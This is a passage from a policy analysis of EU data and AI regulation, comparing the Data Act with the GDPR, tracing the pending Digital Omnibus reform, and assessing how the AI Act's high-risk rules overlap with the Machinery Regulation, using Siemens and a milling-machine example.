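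The association supported some measures to ease the burden on companies. According to *Artikel mit Schlagwort 'Sektor-Exit'* (2026), it welcomed the longer deadlines in the May deal, even though they postpone some of its members' paid work.

### The other side of the Data Act

All these groups were defending the AI Act. The Data Act, Busch's other target, benefits different people, many of them customers of companies like Siemens. With a milling machine's vibration data, an independent repairer can diagnose a fault and compete with the manufacturer for the job. To predict breakdowns, a small software company needs the same kind of data from many makes of machine. Without a legal right to the data, both would depend on the goodwill of manufacturers that may sell the same services themselves.

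In March, Busch asked why the law should regulate data sharing between two companies that have a contract. From the customer's point of view, one reason is that a workshop buying one machine from a large manufacturer may have little choice but to sign the terms it is given. The Data Act requires an agreement on data use, which at least lets the workshop ask for something in return, such as a lower price or better service. If the law gave manufacturers the freer use of product data that Busch requested in November, their customers could lose that bargaining position.

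Manufacturers have a serious objection, because data can reveal how a machine works. A rival that obtained enough of this data through a customer might learn what the manufacturer had spent years finding out. The risk is greatest when the recipient builds competing machines, and much smaller when it is a local repair shop. Siemens has an interest on both sides, because it is also a user under the Data Act whenever it buys a connected machine for its own factories.

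## Whether EU law treats machine data like personal data

Busch's complaint that EU law treats machine data "the same way as personal data" is wrong if taken literally, because much of the GDPR has no counterpart in the Data Act. But a machine's owner has rights to its data that closely resemble a person's rights under the GDPR. A manufacturer that wants to use the machine's data, for example to train an AI model, also has fewer options under the Data Act than a company that wants to use personal data has under the GDPR.

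The Data Act makes the distinction between personal and non-personal data that Busch said was missing. Its definitions, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)68* reproduces, use the GDPR's meaning of personal data and classify all other data as non-personal. A motor's temperature is non-personal unless someone can link it to a person.

### What a manufacturer must do

The European Union's Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), covers products that collect data about their performance, use or surroundings and can transmit those data. This includes industrial machinery but not prototypes. Companies must share raw readings, such as temperature, pressure or acceleration, and readings they have processed just enough to make them usable. They do not have to share what they work out from the readings with their own complex algorithms.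 A manufacturer must therefore hand over a bearing's vibration readings but can keep its forecast of when the bearing will fail. The manufacturer also has some control over how much falls under the Act, because only data that it designed to be retrievable count as product data.

Article 3 requires manufacturers to build connected products so that users can get the data easily, securely and free of charge, and directly from the product where relevant and technically feasible. Before the sale, the seller must tell the customer what data the product generates, roughly how much, and how to retrieve it. The design requirement covers products placed on the market after 12 September 2026, so Siemens did not yet have to meet it when Busch spoke in Hannover.

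If the user cannot read the data directly from the machine, Article 4 of the Data Act requires the data holder to supply it on request, free of charge. The data must be of the same quality as the data holder's own and, where feasible, supplied in real time.

Article 5 lets the user send the data to another company, such as a repair firm. The data holder may charge that company reasonable compensation, but a small or medium-sized recipient pays no more than the cost of supplying the data. The largest platform companies, which the EU calls gatekeepers, cannot receive data this way. They include Microsoft, Siemens's partner on its factory assistant.

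Article 4(13) of the Data Act is the provision that matters most to a company that wants to train AI. According to the wording reproduced by DATUREX, a data protection consultancy in Dresden, a data holder may use non-personal data from the product only "on the basis of a contract with the user". Even with a contract, the holder may not use the data to learn about the user's finances, assets or production methods in ways that could weaken the user's position in its own market.

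Article 4(14) also bars a data holder from giving non-personal product data to third parties except to fulfil its contract with the user. This affects companies that pool data, such as those in the machine tool alliance Busch described to investors. They can contribute readings from their own factories, where they are the users. To contribute readings from machines they have sold, their contracts with the buyers would have to provide for it.

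Until the Act began to apply, a manufacturer whose machines sent readings to its servers could use those readings largely as it liked, because it controlled them and the customer had no general right to object. Legislators chose not to turn that control into a legal right. According to the preamble, the Act gives data holders no new right to use the data, since manufacturer and user both help to generate it, and the user bears the risks of the product and should share the benefits of its data.

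In March, Busch objected that companies with a contract need no regulation. This is a weak objection to Article 4(13), which requires little more than a contract. It makes more sense against Article 5, under which a manufacturer may have to supply data to a company with which it neither has nor ever wanted a contract.

### Trade secrets, competing products and cloud services

A manufacturer cannot refuse a request merely because the data contain a trade secret. It must first identify the secret and agree on protective measures, such as a confidentiality agreement or restricted access, with the user or the company receiving the data. If they cannot agree, or the recipient ignores the measures, the manufacturer may withhold the data. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026) explains that the manufacturer may refuse outright only in exceptional circumstances, and must show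 case by case that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage despite the measures. It must also notify the national authority, and the user can challenge the decision.

This protects a manufacturer with one valuable secret better than one that regards most of its data as sensitive. To refuse a request for data, a manufacturer has to explain why disclosing particular readings would damage it, and it may have to do so for each request. Some governments called that proof too bureaucratic, according to the same note. But a lighter test would make it easier for manufacturers to call ordinary repair data secret, and a repair firm could not check that claim without seeing the data.

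The Act also forbids users and recipients to use the data to develop a product that competes with the one the data came from. During the original negotiations, member states extended this ban to stop users from passing data to a third party for the same purpose, according to a drafting note from the Council of the EU (2023). The ban does not cover competing services, so a rival can use the data to repair or optimise a machine even if the manufacturer sells the same service. Manufacturers fear that this distinction between products and services is hard to enforce, since an engineer who has studied the data to service a machine cannot forget it when designing a competing one.

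Other chapters of the Act have less to do with machines. A customer of a cloud service can switch to another provider with at most two months' notice, and the old provider must help move the data, normally within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, the old provider may no longer charge for switching. These rules concern Siemens because it increasingly sells industrial software online, and they explain why it asked for an exemption in June. It is unclear how much of that software the rules cover. In *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the definition of a "data processing service" contested, especially for software that customers use online. The firm also considers it unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or only demand that the provider transfer the data.

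Cloud providers must also protect non-personal data held in the EU from foreign governments. If, for example, an American court orders a provider to hand over a European factory's data, and this would conflict with EU or national law, the provider may generally comply only under an international agreement or if the foreign legal system offers certain safeguards. Legislators carried this idea over from the GDPR, which contains a similar rule for personal data.

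### The two laws side by side

| | GDPR | Data Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interest the law protects | The person whom the data describe | The user of the product, often a company |
| What a company needs before using the data | One of six legal bases, including consent, a contract with the person, and legitimate interests | For non-personal data, a contract with the user |
| Right of access | The person can demand a copy | The user can demand the data, in real time where feasible |
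| Right to have data sent elsewhere | Data that the person provided, if the company processes them automatically under consent or a contract | Raw and lightly processed data from the product that the data holder can readily obtain |
| Sending data outside the EU | Only if the destination protects them adequately or another listed condition applies | No general restriction, but cloud providers must resist some foreign government demands |
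| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Each member state decides, but data protection authorities can fine up to the GDPR maximum in cases within their remit |

The two laws are most alike in their rights of access and transfer, and Busch's comparison may not seem absurd to a software engineer who has to build export functions for both. A company that receives a request under either law has to find the data, check who is asking, and supply the data in a usable format. The right to have data sent elsewhere is even broader for machine data than for personal data. People can move only data they provided to a company, and only in some circumstances, while a machine's owner can also move data that the machine recorded unprompted, even in standby.

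The two laws have almost opposite purposes, however. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The Data Act is meant to increase data sharing. Its preamble lists obstacles that the European Union wants to remove, including data locked up in separate systems and companies that abuse their bargaining power. A person can withdraw consent at any time and can often demand erasure, whereas a workshop that has signed a contract on its machine data is bound by it for the agreed term.

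The rules on sending data abroad differ even more. With its customers' agreement, Siemens could send vibration readings from a factory in Bavaria to its development centre in Seattle without meeting any of the GDPR's conditions for transfers. The EU is more liberal here than China, whose exception for machine data Busch had praised in Beijing. If the readings identified workers, Siemens would need a ground for the transfer under the GDPR and could face much higher fines for violations, up to 4% of its annual revenue, or about €3.2 billion based on the 2025 financial year.

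The second row of the table shows the difference that is worst for manufacturers, and on this point Busch would be better off if EU law did treat machine data like personal data. Under the GDPR, a company that lacks a person's consent may still be able to use the data if it has a legitimate interest, such as improving a product, and the person's interests do not outweigh it. The Data Act gives manufacturers no such alternative for non-personal data. If the owner of a press refuses to sign, the manufacturer may not use even harmless data such as the temperature of the hydraulic oil.

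This does not make personal data easier to use overall. A company that relies on legitimate interests must weigh them against the interests of the people concerned, tell those people what it is doing, and consider their objections. It has none of these duties for data that concerns only a machine. Many manufacturers can also get permission to use machine data through one clause in a sales contract. But the lack of a legitimate-interests option for machine data is the strongest evidence for the complaint behind Busch's sentence, and he did not mention it in Hannover.

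### When a machine's log identifies its operator

Many industrial logs contain both machine data and personal data. A press may record its pressure and temperature alongside the badge number of the worker who started it. The badge number is personal data, and the pressure can become personal data too if it shows how fast that worker works. Even a log without names can be personal data in a small workshop where one person runs the press on each shift and a posted shift plan shows who it was.

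Both laws apply to such a log, and the Data Act does not override the GDPR. The user of the press is the company that owns it, but the person in the log is an employee. According to the Act's preamble, the Act supplies no legal basis for handing over personal data when the user is not the person concerned. The employer and any company it sends the log to each need a basis under the GDPR. As an alternative, the preamble suggests anonymising the personal data before passing them on.

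Busch's complaint has a practical basis here, because someone has to examine the log and decide which columns identify people, and until then a cautious company may handle all of it as personal data. The difficulty of separating the two depends on the product. Removing a badge number from a press log is simple, but a camera that films workers' hands records people almost continuously, and blurring them could destroy the information the AI needs.

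Whether a log identifies anyone can also depend on who has it. The employer knows which worker has badge 4117, but the manufacturer may have no way to find out. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026), Germany called it crucial to write this idea, known as relative anonymity, into the GDPR, following a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Czechia warned in the same document that companies could misuse such a rule by setting up artificial chains of firms that handle the data but cannot identify anyone.

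The governments have since agreed on a version of it as their negotiating position. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they would keep the definition of personal data but add a rule on pseudonymised data, in which a code such as a badge number replaces the name. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that such data would not count as personal for a recipient that cannot identify the person. They would become personal again if the recipient passed them to someone who can. A company that processes data on another's behalf would remain under the GDPR in any case.

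If the proposed amendment to the GDPR became law, a manufacturer could receive a press log with badge numbers but no names, and use it for its own purposes outside the GDPR. It would still need a contract with the machine's owner under the Data Act. The amendment is the change that most closely matches what Busch said about machine data and personal data, though in Hannover he named the Data Act, not the GDPR.

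### A machine tool and two firms that want its data

Suppose a workshop buys a milling machine from a machine builder, and the machine has a Siemens controller, the computer that steers the cutting tool. A sensor on the spindle, the rotating shaft that holds the tool, measures vibration, and the controller sends the readings to an online service that Siemens runs for the workshop. Siemens wants to use the readings to train a model that recognises worn bearings. A local service firm wants them so that it can maintain the machine more cheaply than Siemens or the builder.

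It is not obvious who the data holder is, because the Act's definition is circular, as Greenberg Traurig notes. A data holder is whoever has the right or duty to use data or make them available, yet whether a company has that duty depends on whether it is the data holder. In this case Siemens probably qualifies, because it receives the readings and controls access to them. If the readings went only to the builder's servers, the builder would be the data holder. Siemens could then get data from its own controller only if the workshop asked the builder to send them or had agreed to it in their contract.

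As data holder, Siemens needs a contract with the workshop before it can train its model on the machine's data. The workshop bought the machine from the builder and may never have signed anything with Siemens, but Siemens can ask for its agreement when it signs up for the online service. A standard clause could cover thousands of customers, provided it is fair. Under the Act, an unfair data clause that one company imposes on another does not bind the other company. A clause is unfair, for example, if it lets the stronger party use commercially sensitive data in a way that seriously harms the other. Machines already in use are harder to cover, because their owners may have signed contracts that do not mention data, and Siemens would have to approach them for a new agreement.

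If the workshop agrees, Siemens can use the readings to learn to detect worn bearings, but it may not use them against the workshop. Vibration also shows when the machine is running and how hard it is cutting, so Siemens could estimate how many orders the workshop has. Using that estimate to charge a busy customer more would probably break the Act, even with a valid contract.

The service firm gets its readings from Siemens at the workshop's request. Siemens must send them without undue delay, even though the firm competes with it for maintenance work. Siemens can ask the firm for compensation, but no more than Siemens's costs if the firm is small. The firm may use the readings only for purposes it has agreed with the workshop. These can include training its own model to recognise worn bearings, because a maintenance model competes with Siemens's service and not with the milling machine.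 Using the readings to design a rival milling machine would be illegal. It is less certain whether the firm could use them to design a rival controller, because the controller might count as a connected product in its own right or only as part of the machine.

Siemens might object that very detailed readings reveal how its controller suppresses vibration, which is a trade secret. It would then have to identify which readings reveal the secret and propose safeguards, such as a confidentiality agreement or access on Siemens's own servers. A general fear of competition would not justify a refusal. Even if the firm gets all the readings, it has no right to Siemens's finished model or the warnings that the model produces.

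If the controller also records which operator was logged in, the parties can usually leave that column out, since a model can recognise a worn bearing without it. The rest of the dispute then does not involve personal data. Both firms need the workshop's agreement, and neither has priority. Siemens can reasonably complain that it has lost its exclusive position because it must now share readings it collected with its own technology, but the GDPR did not cause that loss.

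### The pending reform of the Data Act

The Data Act began to apply on 12 September 2025, and four days later the Commission opened a call for evidence on data law and other digital rules, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. It published its proposal to change them on 19 November. In *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* (2026), EDRi raised the same objection as over the AI Act, that the EU was rewriting laws before anyone had tested them in practice. That is a fair criticism of changes that rest on predicted harm, but it has less force against fixing drafting errors, such as the circular definition of a data holder, that can be found without practical experience.

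This data proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026. It would reduce five data laws to two, the GDPR and an enlarged Data Act. Public authorities could demand companies' data only in connection with emergencies such as natural disasters. The Commission also proposed deleting a rule on smart contracts, programs that carry out data-sharing agreements automatically.

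For Siemens, the more relevant changes concern trade secrets and cloud services. The Commission proposed a new ground for refusing access to data when a trade secret could reach companies under the control of countries with weaker protection. Siemens might use it to refuse a request involving a foreign-owned service firm, but it would have to demonstrate a high risk in each case. The member states wanted to go further. Greenberg Traurig reports that their compromise text would drop the "exceptional circumstances" requirement and let a manufacturer refuse if serious damage was likely, rather than highly likely.

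Governments disagreed about how strongly to protect trade secrets. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* lists Portugal, Italy, Austria, Spain and France alongside Germany as wanting stronger protection. Czechia, in its June comments, argued that the new text made the exceptions so widely usable that it undermined the Act's main principles, and counted the Netherlands, Belgium, Malta and Greece among those who preferred an earlier version. Industry went much further than the governments, with a position paper from the Czech industry confederation, SPCR (2026), calling for all trade secrets to be excluded from the Act. Manufacturers would then no longer have to prove economic harm, but the customer's right to data would depend heavily on what the manufacturer chose to call secret.

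The proposal offers Siemens little on cloud services. The draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, would exempt online services from most switching duties if the provider had adapted most of their features to one customer and the contract was signed by 12 September 2025. It would also allow proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early. New contracts for Siemens's standard industrial software would not get the exemption the company wanted.

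The draft does not amend Article 4(13), so it leaves out the change Busch requested in his November interview in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, which would let manufacturers use the data from their products. Germany had asked for it too. In its June comments, it urged other governments to make it easier to use product data to develop, train and test AI, and warned that Merz might raise their lack of ambition with other heads of government that week. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that the Council took the proposal off its agenda at the end of June after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. Industry associations welcomed the delay because they hoped for a more ambitious text.

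Austria made the request most precisely. Its government rejected the proposed compromise in a statement of 8 October, APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026). It wanted manufacturers to be able to use non-personal product data to develop, train, test and validate AI and to improve their products, with safeguards for personal data, trade secrets and intellectual property. It also wanted lighter switching duties for online software, close to what Siemens had requested.

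The governments agreed on their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Two of the three had asked for manufacturers to be allowed to use product data for AI, so their votes suggest that the agreed text does not give them what they wanted. The votes don't prove this, because Germany also had other objections. Cornelißen reports that it thought the protection of trade secrets was too weak, and Rudl reports that it had wanted an assessment of the new cookie rules' effects.

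The same position would make AI training on personal data easier by stating in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards and the right to object. Cornelißen notes that many AI providers already do so, although lawyers dispute whether they may. If the EU adopted this rule and left Article 4(13) alone, a company could in some cases train a model on information about people without asking them, but a manufacturer would still need a contract with its customer to train one on a milling machine's vibration data. Busch would then have better grounds than he had in April to complain that the EU has its priorities wrong.

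None of this is law yet. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Two parliamentary committees produced a joint draft in June that would add provisions on oversight of the Data Act, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Ströbele Romero reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) that the political groups were still far apart in early October. The EU's heads of government had wanted all such simplification laws agreed by the end of 2026, but that deadline is out of reach. The Data Act of 2023 still applies unchanged, so Siemens still needs the contract from the workshop.

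## How much industrial AI the AI Act burdened

As it stood in April 2026, the AI Act would have applied its high-risk requirements to only a small part of industrial AI, mainly systems that protect people from machines or keep infrastructure such as power grids safe. The requirements would not have applied to most software that helps engineers design a factory or helps managers run it more cheaply. For the systems that were covered, the charge of double regulation is partly right. The Machinery Regulation already deals with risk assessment and tampering, but it sets no standard for the data used to train a manufacturer's AI. Manufacturers had a stronger complaint about uncertainty, because they could not yet know exactly which systems counted as high-risk or how to show that they complied.

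### Two routes to high-risk status

The AI Act can classify an AI system as high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. Article 6(1) covers classification by product and sets two conditions, both of which must be met. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also be one that "is required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment", according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page. This assessment is a check by an independent testing body before sale.

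A part can count as a safety component because its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, or because its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate this with household gas appliances. AI that tunes combustion to save fuel has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or a build-up of carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its mistakes cause discomfort or waste money.

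The condition about outside checks is harder to apply to machines. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), lists 25 especially dangerous categories in two parts. An independent body must always check the six categories in Part A. Part B has 19, including metal presses that workers load by hand and devices that detect people. Their manufacturers may do the check themselves if they follow harmonised standards (technical standards the EU has recognised as a way of meeting a law) that cover all the relevant safety requirements.

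industriAll Europe assumed that the AI Act reached only the six categories in Part A. A summary of the machinery law, the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, also names only those six as needing a compulsory outside check. But in its draft guidelines the Commission counted all 25. It reasoned that Part B machines face extra scrutiny in any case, from either a testing body or compulsory standards, and that a manufacturer's choice of procedure should not decide the risk class of its AI. As support it cited the EU's new toy safety law, whose preamble makes the same point about toys.

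A manufacturer could argue that nobody is "required" to undergo a check that the law allows them to avoid. The Commission notes in the opening part of its guidelines, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), that they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If Part B counts, the Act covered safety AI in hand-loaded presses, plastics-moulding machines and woodworking saws; otherwise, it covered little on a factory floor beyond safety functions that learn.

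The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring and managing workers. It also includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission read the infrastructure entry narrowly in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The AI must directly protect the physical infrastructure, which rules out software that only informs, optimises or guards against hackers. Its user must also be an operator that a member state has designated as critical under a separate EU directive.

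A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. Its provider must then document the reasons and enter the system in an EU database. The Act has no such exemption for AI in products.

### Four systems put to the test

An assistant that writes code for machine controllers, like Siemens's Eigen Engineering Agent, would probably not be high-risk. The Commission's examples of AI in regulated products do not include such a tool, but its definitions suggest this reading. A safety component must be part of a product or intended to become part of one, and only the code the assistant writes ends up in the machine. The assistant is also not a machine or a safety device itself, so it does not meet the first condition of Article 6(1), whether or not an outside check is required. Annex III does not list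 industrial programming either.

A mistake in the code could start a press while a worker's hand is inside. Machinery law covers this danger whether a person or an AI wrote the code, because it requires manufacturers to make sure that errors in a machine's control logic do not lead to hazardous situations. The classification could change if the assistant stayed connected and altered a running machine's program by itself. The Commission considers that add-ons and remote services can be high-risk too.

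Whether a predictive maintenance model is high-risk depends on the machine and the part. A model that recognises worn spindle bearings in a workshop's milling machine is meant to avoid downtime, which is not a safety purpose. Its failure might still count as endangering property, because a seized bearing can wreck the spindle. Either way, the model is not high-risk, because metal milling machines are in neither part of the Machinery Regulation's list and so need no outside check.

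On the Commission's reading, the same kind of model is high-risk if it monitors the brake of a hand-loaded metal press, even though the software might be nearly identical to that used for the bearing. A worn brake could let the press close on a worker, and the Commission counts detecting wear in safety-related parts as a safety function. The press is also in Part B.

Predictive maintenance of infrastructure is harder still to classify. The Commission's general rule covers AI that detects the need for maintenance if skipping the work could directly endanger the infrastructure and people. Yet its examples exclude maintenance AI for gas pipelines and roads, because other safety systems work independently of it. The provider therefore has to work out whether something else would prevent an accident if the AI missed a fault. Before the draft appeared, *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, a 2026 study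 by Germany's appliedAI Institute, which helps companies comply with the Act, suggested that maintenance AI for wind turbines might be high-risk.

A machine-learning function that stops a robot when a person comes near clearly meets the first condition, and the Commission gives a nearly identical example of a safety component. It is harder to tell whether the function needs an outside check, because the Machinery Regulation puts machine learning that performs safety functions in Part A if it has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" but does not define the phrase. According to Cristal Standards (2025), a trade blog, it is unclear whether this covers only models that keep learning after sale or also models that the manufacturer trained beforehand and then froze. Most models in use are frozen.

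Whether the robot's stopping function is high-risk depends on whether it keeps learning and how it is sold, though the worker beside the robot faces much the same danger in each case. If the function keeps learning, it belongs in Part A and is high-risk on any reading. If a company sells a version that no longer learns as a separate sensor, that version is a device for detecting people, so it belongs in Part B and is high-risk if the Commission is right. But if the robot's manufacturer builds that version into the robot, the function may not be high-risk, because ordinary industrial robots are in neither part of the list.

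AI that manages the safety of a power grid falls under Annex III. The Machinery Regulation does not apply to high-voltage switchgear and transformers. If a national grid operator is a designated critical entity, AI that it uses to disconnect an overloaded line before the line starts a fire is high-risk, because the system directly protects the grid and the people near it. The same system would not be high-risk if its provider intended it only for small utilities without that status.

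AI that only advises the grid operator is harder to classify. The Commission counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown. It does not count a system that detects anomalies and warns the control centre of a likely outage, because the operator decides what to do and has other safeguards. The same software could fit both descriptions. The Commission also excludes forecasts of demand and of grid imbalance, even though errors in the imbalance forecasts could affect the grid's stability.

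A supplier such as Siemens may not know which of its customers are critical entities, because customers do not have to disclose that status. The Commission responds that customers can require compliant AI in their contracts without giving the reason. That protects their confidentiality, but a supplier with many grid customers would have an incentive to build one version that meets the high-risk requirements and sell it to all of them, including those that don't need it.

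### The AI Act beside the Machinery Regulation

Double regulation would have arisen only for machinery AI that met both conditions of Article 6(1), such as a robot's stopping function that keeps learning. Lawyers agree that the rules as written would have created it. The law firm Covington calls the arrangement a "dual-compliance model" on its blog, Inside Privacy, and Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, also describe two laws applying cumulatively. The amount of duplicated work would have varied by requirement.

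| Subject | AI Act, for high-risk systems | Machinery Regulation | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Hazards to people, including foreseeable ones from a machine that learns | Duplicated for safety, new for rights |
| Training data | Relevant, sufficiently representative, as free of errors as possible | No standard for the quality of training data | New |
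| Documentation | Technical file and instructions, including the AI's accuracy and limits | Technical file and instructions | Same form, partly new content |
| Tampering | Protection against attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool the AI | Protection of safety software against corruption and foreseeable attacks | Partly duplicated |
| Logs | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Data on safety decisions for one year, records of safety software versions for five | Overlapping, with different periods and purposes |
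| Human control | People can monitor the system and override it | Operators can stop the machine, and its behaviour can be corrected at all times | Overlapping, with a possible conflict |
| Learning after sale | Measures against feedback loops that distort later results | No changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard | Machinery law stricter |

The duplication is clearest in risk assessment. The most important new requirement concerns training data, which matters because a camera trained only on bare hands may not recognize gloved ones.

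Machinery law requires more than the AI Act in some respects. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Where relevant, it must communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. The regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce psychological stress, partly by "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". This partly addresses EDRi's concern about machines that set the pace of work, but it is a design rule and gives workers no right to challenge how an employer uses the machine.

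The two laws conflict most plainly in how they define a safety component. Under the Machinery Regulation, it is a part that a company sells separately, that has a safety function, and that the machine could run without. The AI Act's definition also covers any part whose failure would endanger someone. AI that steers a robot arm can therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under machinery law. The Commission insists that only the AI Act's definition matters for classifying AI, so a manufacturer has to assess the same part against both definitions.

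The two laws' logging rules also fit together badly. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep data on a machine's safety decisions "exclusively" to prove compliance when an authority asks. The AI Act requires logs partly so that companies can spot problems while the system is in use. A careful lawyer might advise keeping two logs, which would cost little but is the kind of duplication manufacturers complain about.

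The AI Act and machinery law conflict over human control, but engineers can mostly resolve the conflict through design. The AI Act requires that people be able to override a high-risk system, whereas machinery law requires protective devices to remain fully effective or give a stop command. For example, nobody should be able to override a camera that has just detected a hand in a press. A manufacturer could satisfy both laws by letting the operator switch off the camera and making the press stop whenever the camera is off, since the AI Act requires only that human oversight be appropriate and proportionate.

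The Act also let manufacturers reduce the duplicate work by building its requirements into their existing procedures, as industriAll Europe argued, and it required AI standards to be consistent with product standards. The Commission concluded in its draft that companies could comply with both laws "within a single compliance framework". That is too optimistic where definitions differ. The EU's legislators were less confident, and in their compromise text, published by the Council of the EU, they acknowledged that product law may in some cases already provide as much protection as the AI Act, or more.

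### What share of AI counts as high-risk

In its 2021 assessment of the planned law, the Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. Later studies produced higher figures, but they counted different things.

appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (March 2023) tested more than 100 AI systems used in companies against drafts of the Act. It classified 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk. The other 40 percent were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. The collection grew to 641 systems in the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024). The institute says most of them come from industry, which makes the data more relevant to Siemens than a general sample. But it classified the systems in 2023 and did not apply the exemption for narrow and preparatory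 tasks, so it may have counted too many as high-risk.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets* covers 628 German AI startups and 2,451 uses of their products. The appliedAI Institute took descriptions from the companies' websites, had a language model classify each use under the AI Act, and then had legal experts review the results. It could not classify 69 startups, and it rated 142 of the remaining 559 (25.4 percent) as high-risk. Another 147 had only transparency duties, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI, and 270 were low-risk.

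The institute concluded that the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 percent does not hold for German AI startups. The comparison is unfair because the Commission estimated the share of applications that would be high-risk, while the institute counted a startup as high-risk if even one of its uses was. The startups averaged about four uses each. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one high-risk use, less than 6 percent of all uses would be high-risk. The true share is probably higher, but the study does not show that it exceeds 15 percent.

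The results are more reassuring for factories. The institute found high shares of low-risk AI in production and in research and development, and more high-risk AI in health, transport and human resources. But the production sample covers only 40 uses, and the study gives no separate figure for machinery. It is also inconsistent about "operations", which it describes in one place as mostly low-risk and in another as a concentration of high-risk AI. The institute finished its classification before the Commission published the draft guidelines, which treat the high-risk category narrowly for infrastructure but broadly for machines, so a new count could find either more or less high-risk AI.

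Few startups sell safety controls for both factories and power grids, as Siemens does, so a startup sample cannot show how much of Siemens's own AI was high-risk. Siemens may have had an unusually large share of high-risk products for an industrial company. But its trains were already under Section B of Annex I, so the high-risk requirements did not apply directly to AI in them.

### What compliance would cost

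The cost estimates differ widely because they assume different starting points. The Commission figure that ZVEI cited, at most €40,400, assumes existing systems. Researchers led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, whose study supported the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one product, a range the appliedAI Institute quotes.

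Most machine builders are probably closer to the lower estimate, because machinery law already requires them to assess risks and document their designs. An AI startup selling its first safety product to a factory is closer to the higher one. A company of 50 people could hire about three engineers for €300,000, so the Act may have been a serious obstacle for Siemens's smaller suppliers and competitors.

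Applied to all 38 of Siemens's AI offerings, even the higher estimate comes to only about €12 million in the first year, or 1.2 percent of the €1 billion investment. Surely far fewer than 38 of them are high-risk. Costs at a large company could be higher than at one with 50 employees, and the estimate leaves out sales lost while a product waits for approval. But direct compliance costs alone cannot explain moving most of the €1 billion out of Europe.

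All these figures are predictions, because manufacturers had no actual costs to report yet. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European AI developers about the coming standards, but chose them from different sectors, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The appliedAI Institute found no difference in private funding between startups in different risk classes. Investors may have thought the costs were small, or may not have considered them yet.

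### Rules without finished standards

A company can comply with the AI Act without using a standard, but it then has to decide what "sufficiently representative" training data means for a camera that detects hands, and defend that decision to a testing body or an authority. If it follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it complies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the finished standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

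The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2026, according to slides published by the Council of the EU. The slides projected delivery in the second half of that year. In October 2025 the two organisations decided, as an "exceptional and temporary" measure, to skip the final vote on a draft that had done well in consultation and deal with remaining comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This would save time, but companies that adopted the first version could soon have to adjust to another.

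The Commission was also late in issuing guidance on which systems were high-risk. The Act required the guidance by 2 February 2026, but in a report published by the Council of the EU that spring, the Commission wrote that it was still preparing the guidelines and that some concepts were therefore unclear. It did not release a draft until May (ITPro, *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*), after Busch had spoken and legislators had agreed to exempt machinery.

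The delay in standards was most serious for infrastructure. When Busch gave his interview, the high-risk requirements for grid safety AI were due to apply in 15 weeks, before most of the standards could be ready. Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026) points out that without a deal to postpone them, the requirements would have taken effect without key standards and guidelines. Systems already on the market would have been exempt until their providers significantly changed the design, so the requirements would have most affected new products and major upgrades.

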